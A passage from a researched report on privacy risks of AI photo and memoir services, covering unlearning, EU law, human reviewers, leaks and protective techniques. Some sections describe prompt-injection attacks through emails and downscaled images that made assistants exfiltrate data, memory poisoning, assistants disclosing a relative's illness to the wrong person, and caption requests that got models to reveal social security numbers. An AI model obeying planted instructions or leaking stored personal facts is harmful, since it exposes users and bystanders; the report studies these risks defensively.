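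If a company erased everything about Tomas to be safe, Marta would lose his name from hundreds of pictures she still wants to search, even though he asked her to remove only one.

#### What embeddings give away

If a company deletes a caption but leaves its embedding in a search index, the caption's text can still be reconstructed from that list of numbers. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes software that guesses a text, compares the guess's embedding with the target, and corrects the guess, repeating this many times. The software recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word. From embeddings of clinical notes, it recovered 89% of the full names.

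Captions are often shorter than 32 tokens. Anyone who had the embedding of "My brother with his birthday cake in his kitchen" and could run the same embedding model, as the company can, could easily reconstruct the caption. The method did much worse on longer passages, so an embedding of a whole chapter of Marta's memoir would reveal less of its wording.

Face measurements can also be partly reversed. Mai, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, generated face images from the measurements alone and tested them against a face recognition system with a strict threshold. The system accepted 95% of the generated faces as a match for the original photo, and 58% as a match for a different photo of the same person. A company that deletes Tomas's pictures but keeps his face measurements could therefore still generate something close to a picture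 of him.

#### Removing data from a trained model

Training makes many small adjustments to a model's parameters, which can number in the billions, using a huge number of examples. No particular group of parameters holds a customer's photo, so the company can't find the photo in the model and delete it. The reliable way to remove the photo's influence is to retrain the model without it, but a company is unlikely to do that for one customer when a large training run costs many millions of dollars.

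In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) proposed a method that reduces the retraining needed to delete someone's data. The company splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' answers. With 20 parts, removing one person's data means retraining only one of the 20 models, provided that all of that person's data is in the same part. The saving shrinks quickly as requests build up. If 100 people spread at random over the parts ask for deletion in the same month, the expected number of models to retrain is 20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), or about 19.9. Splitting the data can also make the system less accurate, which is a serious drawback for companies competing on quality.

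Other methods adjust the finished model so that it stops producing the unwanted material. These are much faster, but the material may still be in the model. Companies often compress models by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which makes them cheaper to run. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested how this compression affects models that have been adjusted to remove material. With methods designed to preserve general ability, the models still had an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. After compression to four bits, they had 83%.

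Even perfect removal wouldn't prevent a new inference. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a model can produce an unwanted output by generalising from other data. A model trained on nothing about Tomas will still have learned what metformin is for, so it will make the same inference if Marta uploads another picture of the shelf.

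The training set is probably a smaller worry for Tomas than the notes, because the note under his name comes up whenever Marta asks about him. Language models memorise some passages, including names and phone numbers, but mostly when the text appears many times in the training data, so one sentence from Marta's recordings is unlikely to reappear in a stranger's chat.

### Storage limits and erasure in EU law

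Under the GDPR's principle of storage limitation, a company may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. The law sets no fixed period, so a company can defend 18 months or five years if it can explain why it needs the data for that long. A company can easily justify keeping a photo library until the user deletes it, because storing the photos is the purpose. It's harder to justify keeping a guess about Tomas's health that long when nobody has looked at it since the book went to the printer.

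The right to erasure lets people demand that a company delete their data, for example when the company no longer needs it, when they withdraw the consent the company relied on, or when the company processed the data unlawfully. The company normally has a month to respond. It can refuse if EU or national law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data for legal claims. The right covers inferences and notes as well as originals, and Tomas has the same right as Marta.

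The GDPR doesn't mention trained models. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in an opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It added that a regulator could order a company to erase an unlawfully used dataset or, if necessary, the model itself. The United States had already ordered the company behind a photo app to erase models.

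### Everalbum has to delete its models

The Californian company Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app that about 12 million people had installed. In February 2017, it added a Friends feature that grouped photos by face and let users name the people in them. The company turned face recognition on for everyone. In 2018, it began asking users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the EU for permission, but most others couldn't turn face recognition off until April 2019. Meanwhile, one of the company's help pages implied that it was off unless the user had chosen it.

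Between September 2017 and August 2019, Everalbum extracted millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public datasets to train its own face recognition models. It used some of the resulting technology in its Friends feature and sold some to business customers under the Paravision brand, without giving them the photos. Everalbum had also promised to delete the photos and videos of people who deactivated their accounts, but it deleted none of them until at least October 2019.

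The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused the company of deceiving its users, and announced a settlement in January 2021 that became final that May. Everalbum had to delete:

- the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts
- the face embeddings of users who hadn't expressly agreed to face recognition
- every face recognition model and algorithm it had developed using Ever users' photos or videos

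The company also had to get express consent before using face recognition on its users' pictures in future, but it paid no fine. Commissioner Rohit Chopra welcomed the requirement to give up the models, because in earlier cases companies had been able to keep technology built with improperly obtained data.

The order may have been a lighter penalty for Everalbum than it seems. The company had closed the Ever app in August 2020 and renamed itself Paravision. It said that the face recognition model it released that September used no data from Ever users, so it already had a replacement for any model it had to delete.

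A European regulator could have reached some of the same results on different grounds. The FTC relied mainly on the difference between what Everalbum told people and what it did, so a company with franker terms might have avoided the case. Under the GDPR, keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts would breach storage limitation even if the company had never promised to delete them. The FTC's order was clearer about the models, however. Under the order, they were gains from the photos that the company had no right to keep, and nobody had to prove that a particular face was still in them.

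### A court stops OpenAI from deleting chats

In the second case, OpenAI wanted to delete chat logs and a court wouldn't let it. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, partly because ChatGPT can reproduce their articles. They wanted the logs as evidence and worried that OpenAI was destroying relevant ones, since people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be more likely to delete their chats. OpenAI called this speculation.

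On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve, until further notice, all output logs it would otherwise delete. The order overrode the 30-day limit on keeping data and covered temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. It applied to the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and to businesses using OpenAI's API without an agreement that nothing would be stored. Enterprise and education customers were exempt.

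OpenAI called the demand an overreach that conflicted with its promises to users. It said it kept the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. Some users tried to join the case, and one argued that the order amounted to mass surveillance. Judge Wang rejected that argument, saying she had ordered a company to retain records, not to hand everyone's chats to the government. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order.

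The parties then negotiated an end to the preservation order, and Judge Wang approved their agreement on 9 October 2025. OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats had stopped on 26 September, and it went back to deleting them within 30 days. It still had to keep the logs it had already preserved, and to go on preserving logs from certain accounts that the publishers had identified. OpenAI could therefore still have a chat that a user deleted in June 2025 long after the order ended.

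The GDPR wouldn't necessarily have prevented this. Its exception for legal claims lets a company refuse to erase data it needs in a lawsuit, and European courts also expect parties to preserve evidence. But an American court order doesn't by itself count as a legal obligation under the GDPR, so OpenAI would have needed another ground for keeping European users' chats. Under the storage limitation principle, it would also have had to show why it needed to keep everyone's deleted chats for the lawsuit rather than a sample. The publishers' concern was reasonable, but very few of those chats can have involved newspaper articles.

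The order could also have affected people who had never used ChatGPT. If Marta's memoir app had rented its model from OpenAI that summer without the special agreement, OpenAI would have had to keep the chapters the model wrote for her, including the one about Tomas's illness. She could have deleted her recordings and closed her account, and the app's maker could truthfully have told her that it had erased everything it held, while OpenAI still had the chapters.

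## Who else sees the material

Software does most of the reading, but paid reviewers, the general public, hackers and courts have also seen what users gave to AI companies or similar services. An assistant can also repeat a stored fact to the wrong person, or follow an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a file. The evidence for these two risks comes mainly from tests.

### Paid reviewers

AI companies pay people to read samples of users' chats, rate the answers and look into possible abuse. On 10 November 2026, an anonymous post claiming that Gemini sends private emails and Drive files to human annotators reached the front page of Hacker News. O'Shei (2026), in *Google opens consumer Drive and email to human review*, repeated the claim the same day and wrote that Google had "quietly reversed" its policy. *Der Nachtrag in Klammern* (2026), a German blog post that compared the anonymous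 post with Google's pages, reported that it consisted of one text file with no screenshots or logs.

In *Our responsible approach to building guardrails for generative AI* (October 2023), Google promised users of Bard, now called Gemini, that content from Gmail, Docs and Drive "is not seen by human reviewers". That sentence is still there, but *Der Nachtrag in Klammern* reports that on 16 October 2026 Google added a note in brackets below it, which allows human review of data from connected apps "in limited circumstances".

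Google explains in *About personalization with Connected Apps* that reviewers, some of them contractors, see a subset of the data that Gemini processes, including summaries, excerpts and inferences from emails and files. If an email is short or especially relevant, "the summary may just be the email or file". The change is older than the November posts suggest. Google described the same kind of review on its help page for Search when only paying subscribers could connect their apps, so the note on the 2023 promise came late.

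Reviewers see only a sample, so O'Shei goes too far in writing that the boundary between automated help and manual labelling "has vanished". Google also disconnects the material from the account and reduces the personal information in it before they see it, though an email may contain a name, an address and a customer number, as noted in the German post.

The 2023 promise never mentioned Google Photos. What a reviewer can see of Tomas's birthday photo depends on how Marta uses it.

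| What Marta does | What a reviewer may see |
|---|---|
| Asks about the photo inside Google Photos | Her question, after Google tries to remove sensitive content; she can opt out |
| Connects Google Photos to Gemini and asks there | Her question, the answer, and summaries or inferences based on the photo |
| Uploads the photo to a Gemini chat with Keep Activity on | The photo and the chat |
| Sends feedback on Gemini's answer | All of the above, possibly including other photos from her library |

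In the second row, Google keeps the picture from reviewers unless there is feedback or suspected abuse. That protects Tomas's face, but the text could be worse for him. A glance at the photo would show only a man with a cake, but a reviewer could learn from the notes that he probably has diabetes.

AI companies have different policies on who can read users' chats. As of 2025, OpenAI let authorised staff and contractors see chats to investigate abuse, handle support or legal matters and, unless the user had opted out, improve its models. Anthropic said its staff couldn't read chats by default, with exceptions for feedback and enforcing its rules. In August 2025, Business Insider reported that contractors reviewing conversations with Meta AI had seen users' names, contact details and selfies. Meta replied that it had strict policies on access to personal data.

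#### Footage from Meta's glasses

Meta's Ray-Ban glasses have a camera and an AI assistant. In February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published interviews with people who worked for Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi. PetaPixel's *Disturbing Report Says Workers are Watching Private Footage* (2026) explains that they labelled images and videos to help Meta's AI interpret them better. The workers described watching people have sex, undress and use the toilet. The Decoder reports that some footage also showed banking information. One worker said of the people in the videos, "I don’t think they know, because if they knew they wouldn’t be recording."

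The footage came from users who had agreed to share data for AI training, according to Fortune (2026). They may have understood very little of what they had agreed to. Meta advertised the glasses as designed "with your privacy in mind". But its terms, as The Decoder describes them, let the assistant automatically process speech, images and sometimes video, and let Meta share that data with third parties. Users can't turn off the automatic processing.

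Meta said that, like other companies, it sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with its AI, and that it filters the material first to protect privacy. If the workers' accounts are accurate, the filter missed the scenes where privacy mattered most. The newspapers couldn't measure how common such scenes were, but the workers had no obvious reason to invent them, and Meta acknowledged that contractors see users' footage.

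Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw* reports that the decision affected 1,108 workers, who got six days' notice, and presents the job losses as a consequence of workers speaking out. The timing is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

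British and Kenyan regulators opened inquiries, and a class action is under way in the United States. A lawyer for the plaintiffs told Fortune in September that the amended complaint now covers bystanders as well as buyers. A partner who walks through the bedroom while someone is wearing the glasses has not agreed to any of this, much like Tomas in his sister's album.

### Conversations published by mistake

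In April 2025, Meta launched an app for Meta AI with a public feed called Discover. By June, journalists were finding posts there that contained medical questions, home addresses and details of court cases, often next to the user's real name. The users had published these posts themselves by tapping "Share" and then "Post", but many apparently didn't realise that everyone could see the result. The mistake is understandable, because "Share" on a phone usually leads to a list of people to choose from.

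Meta replied that chats stay private unless people choose to post them. It added a warning that posts are public and shouldn't include sensitive information, which suggests it didn't think the original screens were clear enough.

ChatGPT users could create a link to a conversation and send it to a friend. In 2025, OpenAI added a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with smaller text explaining that the chat could then appear in web searches. At the end of July, Fast Company found about 4,500 shared conversations through Google, some of them about mental health and relationships. OpenAI removed the option almost immediately. The company's head of security called it a short-lived experiment that had given people too many opportunities to share things by accident.

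OpenAI worked with search engines to remove shared chats from their results, but 404 Media later reported that a researcher had already copied nearly 100,000 of them. That August, Forbes found more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, in Google's results. Those users had only pressed a share button and had received no warning that search engines could list their conversations.

The chats didn't include the user's name unless someone had typed it. But if Marta sent a cousin a link to her chapter and a search engine indexed it, a neighbour could recognise her, and then Tomas, from the details.

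Links can expose other people's contributions too. Gemini users can build small apps in a feature called Canvas, and Google warns that anyone with an app's public link can view and edit the data saved in it. If relatives fill in a family-tree app together, any one of them could let outsiders view and change everyone's entries by forwarding the link.

### Breaches

The closest precedent for a theft of life stories is the theft of therapy notes from Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics. A hacker stole the records of about 33,000 patients and in 2020 tried to blackmail the company. When that failed, the hacker emailed patients, demanding about €200 each to keep their notes private. Some of the notes had already appeared online. No AI was involved, but a memoir service that asks about illness, loss and regret would hold similar material.

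AI companies have left conversations exposed as well. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, open on the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats. DeepSeek secured it after Wiz reported it, but outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone else had found it first.

Another researcher, Sandeep Hodkasia, discovered that he could read other people's Meta AI prompts and answers by changing a number in a request to Meta's servers. Meta fixed the bug in January 2025, paid him $10,000 and said it had found no evidence of abuse. In these two cases we know only that users could have been victims, as Vastaamo's patients were.

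The notes the service derives from the photos would make a theft more useful to a blackmailer. Somebody who stole only Marta's 3,000 photos would have to look through them and work out who everyone was. With the notes as well, they could search for "illness" and get Tomas's name.

### Legal demands

Police, prosecutors and parties to a lawsuit can obtain material that a company holds. Google lists legal process and enforceable government requests among its reasons for processing Gemini data. Companies can challenge a demand that is too broad, but they can't promise customers that they will ignore a valid one.

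Prosecutors have already used chatbot data as evidence. In October 2025, US prosecutors charged a man with starting the fire that became the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. Their evidence included his ChatGPT history and a picture of a burning city he had asked it to make. Most people would accept a search of someone's chatbot data if a court had approved it and limited it to a suspect.

The newspapers' copyright case against OpenAI affected many more people. Besides ordering OpenAI to stop deleting chats, the court told it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the disclosure order in January 2026, finding the safeguards sufficient. The users weren't accused of anything and had no practical way to keep their chats out of the sample.

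A family album would more likely come up in a divorce, a custody dispute or a fight over a will. A court could order Marta herself to hand over her recordings, as it could with a diary. The legal protection for conversations with a lawyer or doctor doesn't normally cover what she tells a memoir app, even though the app may ask the same questions.

### Assistants that repeat a fact to the wrong person

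An assistant with memory can typically see notes about the user while it writes. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) describes the usual format as a flat list, from which the model has to work out what is relevant to the task. If the list includes Tomas's illness, the model can mention it in a message to anyone.

Suppose Marta asks her assistant to tell Ana's teacher that Ana will miss Thursday's trip because of a family appointment. It drafts this:

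> Ana will miss Thursday's trip because of a family appointment. She may also be a little unsettled, as her uncle Tomas has been diagnosed with diabetes.

The first sentence is all Marta asked for. The second sounds considerate, but it gives a teacher an ill man's name without his consent and presents the service's guess as a fact. The teacher may know Tomas's wife, or his mother, who still hasn't heard that he is ill.

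If Marta reads the draft and deletes the sentence, the teacher learns nothing. But she is using the assistant to save time, so she may only skim the draft. An agent with permission to send emails could send it before she reads it at all.

A rule against mentioning health would prevent this email but cause problems in other emails. If Ana had a nut allergy and the school was organising lunch, the teacher would need to know. The assistant therefore has to judge which facts are appropriate for each recipient, which is the kind of judgement contextual integrity is about.

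*CIMemories*, a 2025 benchmark by Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, tests that judgement. Each of its invented users has more than 100 attributes stored in memory, about matters such as health, money and relationships. The test pairs each user with tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord, as *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes. Labels mark whether each fact is appropriate to share for each task. A medical history, for example, is out of place in a loan application but could be essential in a message to a doctor. The researchers count how many facts a model reveals where it shouldn't and how many it leaves out where the task needs them.

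The worst of the frontier models tested had a violation rate of 69%. Models with lower rates often achieved them by also leaving out useful facts, like an assistant that protects Tomas's privacy but omits the nut allergy.

GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, inappropriately revealed 0.1% of stored facts on a single task. After 40 tasks, it had inappropriately revealed 9.6% of them at least once. If every task had carried the same 0.1% risk, the total could not have passed 4%, so some tasks must have carried a much higher risk. When the researchers ran each prompt five times, the total reached 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts on different runs.

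Someone who tries an assistant on one email and sees no problem has learned little about what could happen over a year of use. Each time they press "regenerate", the model may include private details it left out before. Telling the models to be careful about privacy didn't solve the problem, since they tended to share either everything or nothing.

The figures are only a rough guide to 2026 products, because the users were invented, newer models may do better, and a real person would catch some of the mistakes before sending anything. Customising a model can also make such mistakes more likely. *Privacy Collapse* reports that a model fine-tuned to be helpful may bring up sensitive memories where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A memoir company that trained a rented model to sound warm and attentive could make it less discreet without noticing.

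Two papers from 2026 continue this work. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* introduces MemJoin, a benchmark for hidden privacy risks that arise across several sessions. The diabetes note, pieced together from a photo and a recording, would be an example. *Authorization Before Context* deals with memory that leaks from one audience to another. This could happen in a family without anyone sending an email. If Marta's mother borrowed the tablet and asked the memoir service what Tomas had been doing lately, it would probably answer as if Marta had asked.

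Companies acknowledge that assistants can disclose too much. Google warns that Gemini may make mistakes such as "sharing your data with third parties unexpectedly". When Gemini makes a phone call for a user, it first confirms what it plans to tell the other person. But the public evidence about leaks from assistants' memory consists mostly of benchmark results, and a victim might never find out about a leak.

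### Instructions hidden in the material

A language model processes its user's request and the user's files as one stream of text, and it doesn't always separate instructions from other content. In an attack called prompt injection, someone exploits this by hiding a command in an email, a web page or a picture. If the assistant can both read private files and send messages, the command might make it find something personal and pass it on.

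In 2025, the security company Aim Labs showed that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak information from a user's files without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

Pictures can carry instructions too. Many AI systems shrink large images before a model looks at them. The security company Trail of Bits made pictures that looked harmless at full size but showed written commands once shrunk. Its researchers used one of these pictures to get Google's Gemini command-line tool to email them data from a user's calendar. Google replied that the attack worked only if the user had changed the default settings to trust the input.

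An attacker may need to get a false note into an assistant's memory only once. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, cites research on this kind of poisoning, including attacks through images. Marta's album is full of pictures that other people sent her, and she would have no reason to suspect any of them. For family photos, however, researchers have so far demonstrated this risk only in principle, and there are no known victims.

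## Which protections work, and what each leaves exposed

Marta could keep her photos on her own computer, use a cloud service whose operator can't see them, edit them before uploading, or rely on limits built into the model. Each option deals with only some of the risks. Several keep the photos away from the company, for example, but don't stop an assistant from telling Ana's teacher that Tomas is ill.

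### Processing on the device

With on-device processing, the model runs on the user's phone or computer, and the original photos and stories don't go to a server. The company then has no copy for reviewers to look at, hackers to steal or a court to demand.

The main drawback of on-device analysis is lower quality, because a phone can run only fairly small models. This may not matter much for simple searches. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, an open model on the user's own computer did almost as well as the older GPT-4o, though switching to a newer cloud model improved the answers considerably.

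A model can also draw conclusions from photos that stay on the phone. Radway and colleagues point out that an app with permission to read photos can analyse them with a model on the phone as well as with one on a server. Apple lets developers use the model built into its phones, and its acceptable-use policy doesn't explicitly forbid using it to extract sensitive facts about the user. An app could therefore work out on Marta's phone that her brother has diabetes, send only that conclusion to its developer, and still truthfully advertise that her photos never leave her device.

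### Sealed cloud processing

Ordinary encryption protects a photo on its way to a server and in storage, but the server has to decrypt the photo before a model can analyse it. At that point, the operator's staff could normally look at it too. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (2024) and Google's Private AI Compute (2025) aim to let phones use larger models on servers without letting the operator see the requests.

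To prevent this, the server has to prove to the phone which software it is running, a process known as hardware attestation. In simplified form, Apple's version works like this:

1. When the server starts, a security chip calculates a fingerprint of its software. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint and the server's public encryption key with a secret key that never leaves the chip.
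3. Marta's phone checks the signature, which shows that the server has genuine Apple hardware. It then looks for the fingerprint in a public log of software versions.
4. If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts her request so that only a server that has passed them can read it. Otherwise it doesn't send the request.
5. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns an encrypted answer and erases what it received.

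The software in the log doesn't include the tools administrators normally use to access and inspect a running server. Apple also sends requests through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address. An insider who had tampered with one server would therefore struggle to direct Marta's requests to it.

Google applies the same idea to its own AI chips. It first used the system for suggestions on Pixel phones and summaries of voice recordings. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system and found that the timing of relay traffic could, under some conditions, help link a request to a user, a risk Google considered low.

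Attestation shows which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. If the published software kept a copy of every caption, its fingerprint would still match the log and Marta's phone would still send the photo, so somebody has to examine the software. Florian Schaub, a privacy researcher at the University of Michigan, says consumers often can't do this themselves, but that Apple's openness "at least facilitates external validation of their claims".

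The hardware can fail too. In October 2025, researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD server systems with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the server, which rules out most hackers but not the operator, whom the system is meant to keep out. The researchers did not break Apple's chips.

#### Apple's new Siri

Schaub made his comment to Sullivan (2026), whose article *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* describes the assistant that Apple presented in June 2026. In the demonstration, a presenter asked Siri to plan a party for a World Cup match. Siri looked up the schedule, found a mention of coconut cookies in the user's messages, and drafted a group chat invitation that included the recipe.

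To do this, Siri needs access to the messages, mail, photos and calendars that Apple had spent years restricting. Requests too complex for the phone go to Private Cloud Compute. Apple built its most capable cloud model with help from Google's Gemini models, and The Information reported that some of the processing might run on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Sullivan argues that users largely have to take Apple's word that their data is secure there until the company opens this arrangement to outside inspection.

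Even a perfectly sealed server doesn't stop the assistant from using its access badly. The assistant could write the email about Tomas's diabetes there as easily as on an ordinary server. Sullivan also cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": an assistant that can read private data, take in untrusted content and send information out is open to attack through hidden instructions. The new Siri can do all three.

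Users also can't assume that a company with a sealed system uses it for everything. Google's contractors can read summaries of material from apps connected to Gemini, which they couldn't do if only Marta's phone could decrypt the summaries.

### Changing the photos first

Leaving a photo out is the most dependable protection, because a service can't caption a picture it never receives. But the assistant can't search the photos Marta leaves out, and the ones she selects may still reveal a lot.

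#### Hiding the location

Removing the GPS coordinates from a photo takes a second and doesn't change the picture, but models can often work out the location from what the picture shows. *GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) and *Not Where You Think* measured how often models succeed and tested ways to mislead them. The "before" column in the table shows how well models located photos that had no coordinates.

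| Change to the photo | Model | Correct answer means | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover one clue with a white patch | OpenAI o3 | Right city | 28.6% | 25.4% |
| Blur the same clue | OpenAI o3 | Right city | 28.6% | 24.0% |
| GeoCloak's edits | OpenAI o3 | Right city | 28.6% | 9.4% |
| GeoCloak's edits | GPT-5 | Right city | 32.2% | 9.5% |
| GeoCloak's edits | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Right city | 44.6% | 11.8% |
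| GeoShift's edits | GPT-5-mini | Within 1 km | 17.0% | 2.5% |
| GeoShift's edits | Gemini 3 Flash | Within 1 km | 25.7% | 3.8% |

Blurring and covering did little because the models used other clues. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a model recognised a street in Columbus, Ohio, partly from a Tiffany & Co. shopfront. It still named Columbus after the researchers removed the shopfront from the photo. When they added a plaque to José Martí, a Cuban national hero, it guessed Coral Gables, Florida, instead.

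GeoCloak hides real clues to a photo's location and plants false ones. It prompts o3 to list the clues in a photo, then picks one to edit. An image generator makes three versions of the photo: one without the clue, one with a substitute, and one with a new clue added. GeoCloak keeps the version that moves o3's guess furthest from its original answer. Removing the clue alone would have let o3 identify the correct city 22.1% of the time, compared with 13.2% for adding a false one.

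The comparison is a little unfair to blurring and covering, because the formula GeoCloak uses to choose a clue favours small ones. It scores each clue as 0.8 × (1 − *v*) + 0.2 × *r*, where *v* is the share of the picture the clue fills and *r* is its estimated usefulness for finding the place, from 0 to 1. A sign that fills 2% of the picture and has a usefulness of 0.5 scores 0.88, while a shopfront that fills 30% and has the maximum usefulness of 1 scores 0.76. The patch and the blur therefore often went on a small clue when a larger one may have revealed more about the place. Covering every sign and shopfront would probably protect better than the table suggests, but it would also hide much of the picture.

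GeoShift, the method in *Not Where You Think*, picks a false location that resembles the real one and edits several details in the photo to match it. In a photo of a sailing ship in San Diego, it changed the ship's name, replaced the American flag with an Australian one and turned "Berkeley" into "Sydney". These edits survived compression and resizing. With one guess per photo, GPT-5-mini got within 25 km of the real location for 48% of the unprotected photos and 9% of the protected ones. With three guesses, it got that close for 27% of the protected photos.

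Both methods worked on models that weren't used to make the edits. But neither paper tested the leading models of late 2026, and a photo posted online doesn't change as models improve. In 65% of the cases where GeoShift failed, the attacking model had detected that the clues contradicted each other, and stronger models may do so more often. Several photos of the same place would also reveal the edits if one pointed to Sydney and another to Cape Town.

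False clues make more sense for a picture that Marta posts publicly than for her family book, where a false street sign would be absurd. They would also do little to hide her location from her photo service, which has hundreds of her other pictures with coordinates. GeoCloak takes about 75 seconds of image generation per photo on an expensive processor, so her album would take more than 60 hours. It also sends every photo to OpenAI's model several times, so hiding the photos' locations from others requires disclosing the originals to OpenAI.

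#### Blurring faces

Yan and colleagues' tests showed that blurring every face makes it much harder to link pictures of the same person. But blurring doesn't hide objects such as a medicine box, and models can infer a lot from photos with nobody in them.

Researchers who publish image collections can accept blurred faces fairly easily. *Privacy Blur* (2025) compared ways of hiding faces in images used to train models and found that replacing a face with coarse blocks of colour left the images at least as useful as ordinary blurring did. Hiding faces won't work for Marta, who wants them in her family book. She could still blur or crop out the shelf behind Tomas, which would remove the clue to his illness while keeping him and the cake in the photo.

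#### Small changes meant to mislead the model

Another method alters the whole image so slightly that people barely notice. In *Who Can See Through You?*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed each pixel's colour values, which range from 0 to 255, by no more than 6. Their software calculates which changes make a model more likely to answer "unknown" to questions about things like income or health, while still answering ordinary questions. It repeats this calculation up to 1,200 times per image.

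InstructBLIP, an older open model, answered 13.6% of privacy questions after the changes, down from 93.6%. It still answered 94.7% of ordinary questions, compared with 97.0% before. It answered 31.6% of privacy questions that the researchers hadn't used to make the changes. These figures include any answer, right or wrong, so they may overstate how much true information the method protected.

The bigger weakness is that the changes had almost no effect on other models, and Marta doesn't know which model her service uses now or will use next year. The software also needs access to the model's inner workings, which companies such as OpenAI and Google don't provide.

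Some image changes do carry over to other models, but they may make the picture look unnatural. When Xu and colleagues tried one such method, GPT-5's accuracy in naming the city fell from 32.2% to 8.8%, slightly lower than with GeoCloak. But their 20 volunteers thought only 2.4% of the images looked natural, compared with 85.4% of GeoCloak's and 98.1% of the originals.

*Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (2026) reports a better compromise. Its method, CloakDiff, makes changes that are hard to see and that the owner can undo. It lowered several models' performance on a test of private attributes by an average of 45%. Marta could store the altered copies online and restore the originals for printing. But models would still infer many private attributes after a 45% reduction, and *GeoEdit* (2026) states that changes of this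 general kind often stop working after other software processes the image.

### Rewriting the stories

Software can also remove clues from text. In a method called adversarial anonymisation, one model guesses facts about the writer, another edits the text to remove the clues behind those guesses, and the two take turns. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a version in which a model also lists the exact phrases that still leak something and rates each leak from 1 to 5, so that the editing model can concentrate on them.

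Rewriting goes further than masking names because it also targets details like the cello and the bakery, but it often fails. In *Beyond PII* (2025), ChatGPT's rewrites prevented a particular inference in 50% of texts. Rescriber, a tool made for this purpose, found personal information in only 78% of the texts. When it replaced details with placeholders, it succeeded with 24% of those, or about 19% of all the texts. When it made details more general, it succeeded with 12%, or about 9% of all. People who rewrote the texts themselves did better than Rescriber but worse than ChatGPT.

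People sometimes changed the wrong words. One participant tried to hide a writer's education by deleting "career-wise" but left in "MBA". Another did better than ChatGPT by changing a place name to "local ghost story spot" and referring to a monarch only as a man. This worked, but the text lost most of its character.

Sending a story to a cloud service to have private details removed discloses the story to that service. To avoid this, *GRASP* (2026) trains one small model to rewrite the text, infer what it still reveals and assess whether it still reads well, all on the user's own computer. But earlier rewriting methods tend to make the text useless when they run on small models, according to *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025).

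Even successful rewriting defeats much of the purpose of a memoir. Marta could use it on a chapter she wants to share online and keep the original for the family. She could also replace names with placeholders before uploading and put them back before printing. This would keep Tomas's name out of the service's record if she did the same in the photos, but the story would still describe a brother who fell ill at fifty.

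### Limits on the model

#### Refusals

Model makers train their models to refuse some requests for private information. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested this with forms containing invented email addresses, phone numbers and US social security numbers. GPT-4o never gave the social security number when asked for it directly, but gave it 60% of the time when asked to write a caption using it.

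| Information GPT-4o revealed | Direct question | Request for a caption |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 25% | 70% |
| Phone number | 45% | 75% |
| Social security number | 0% | 60% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku protected social security numbers better than GPT-4o, so its failure was avoidable. Gemini revealed the number in 5% of caption requests and Claude in none. But Gemini revealed phone numbers in 30% of caption requests, even though it never did so when asked directly. An instruction to check images for private information raised refusals to nearly 100% in LLaVA 1.6, an open model, but hardly helped another open model. The commercial models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent.

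Still, the result matters for photo services because they routinely caption photos. A model that would refuse to answer "What illness does this man have?" might mention the metformin while describing the kitchen. Refusals also block legitimate requests. In the tyre shop, Woodward needed Gemini to read a licence plate, which a more cautious model might have declined to do.

#### Filters for sensitive facts

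A service could instead check each note before saving it and discard anything about health, religion or similar subjects. This would give more protection than a refusal, because an unsaved note can't leak later. But the photo would still be there, so a future model without the filter could make the same inference.

OpenAI said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user asked. Zaman and Hoque later found that ChatGPT's memory tended to turn passing symptoms into lasting diagnoses, so it was clearly still storing some health information. A filter also has to understand context. It can easily catch "metformin" using a list of drugs, but it could miss "Tomas drank water at the party", which sounds harmless but may suggest that he has stopped drinking alcohol.

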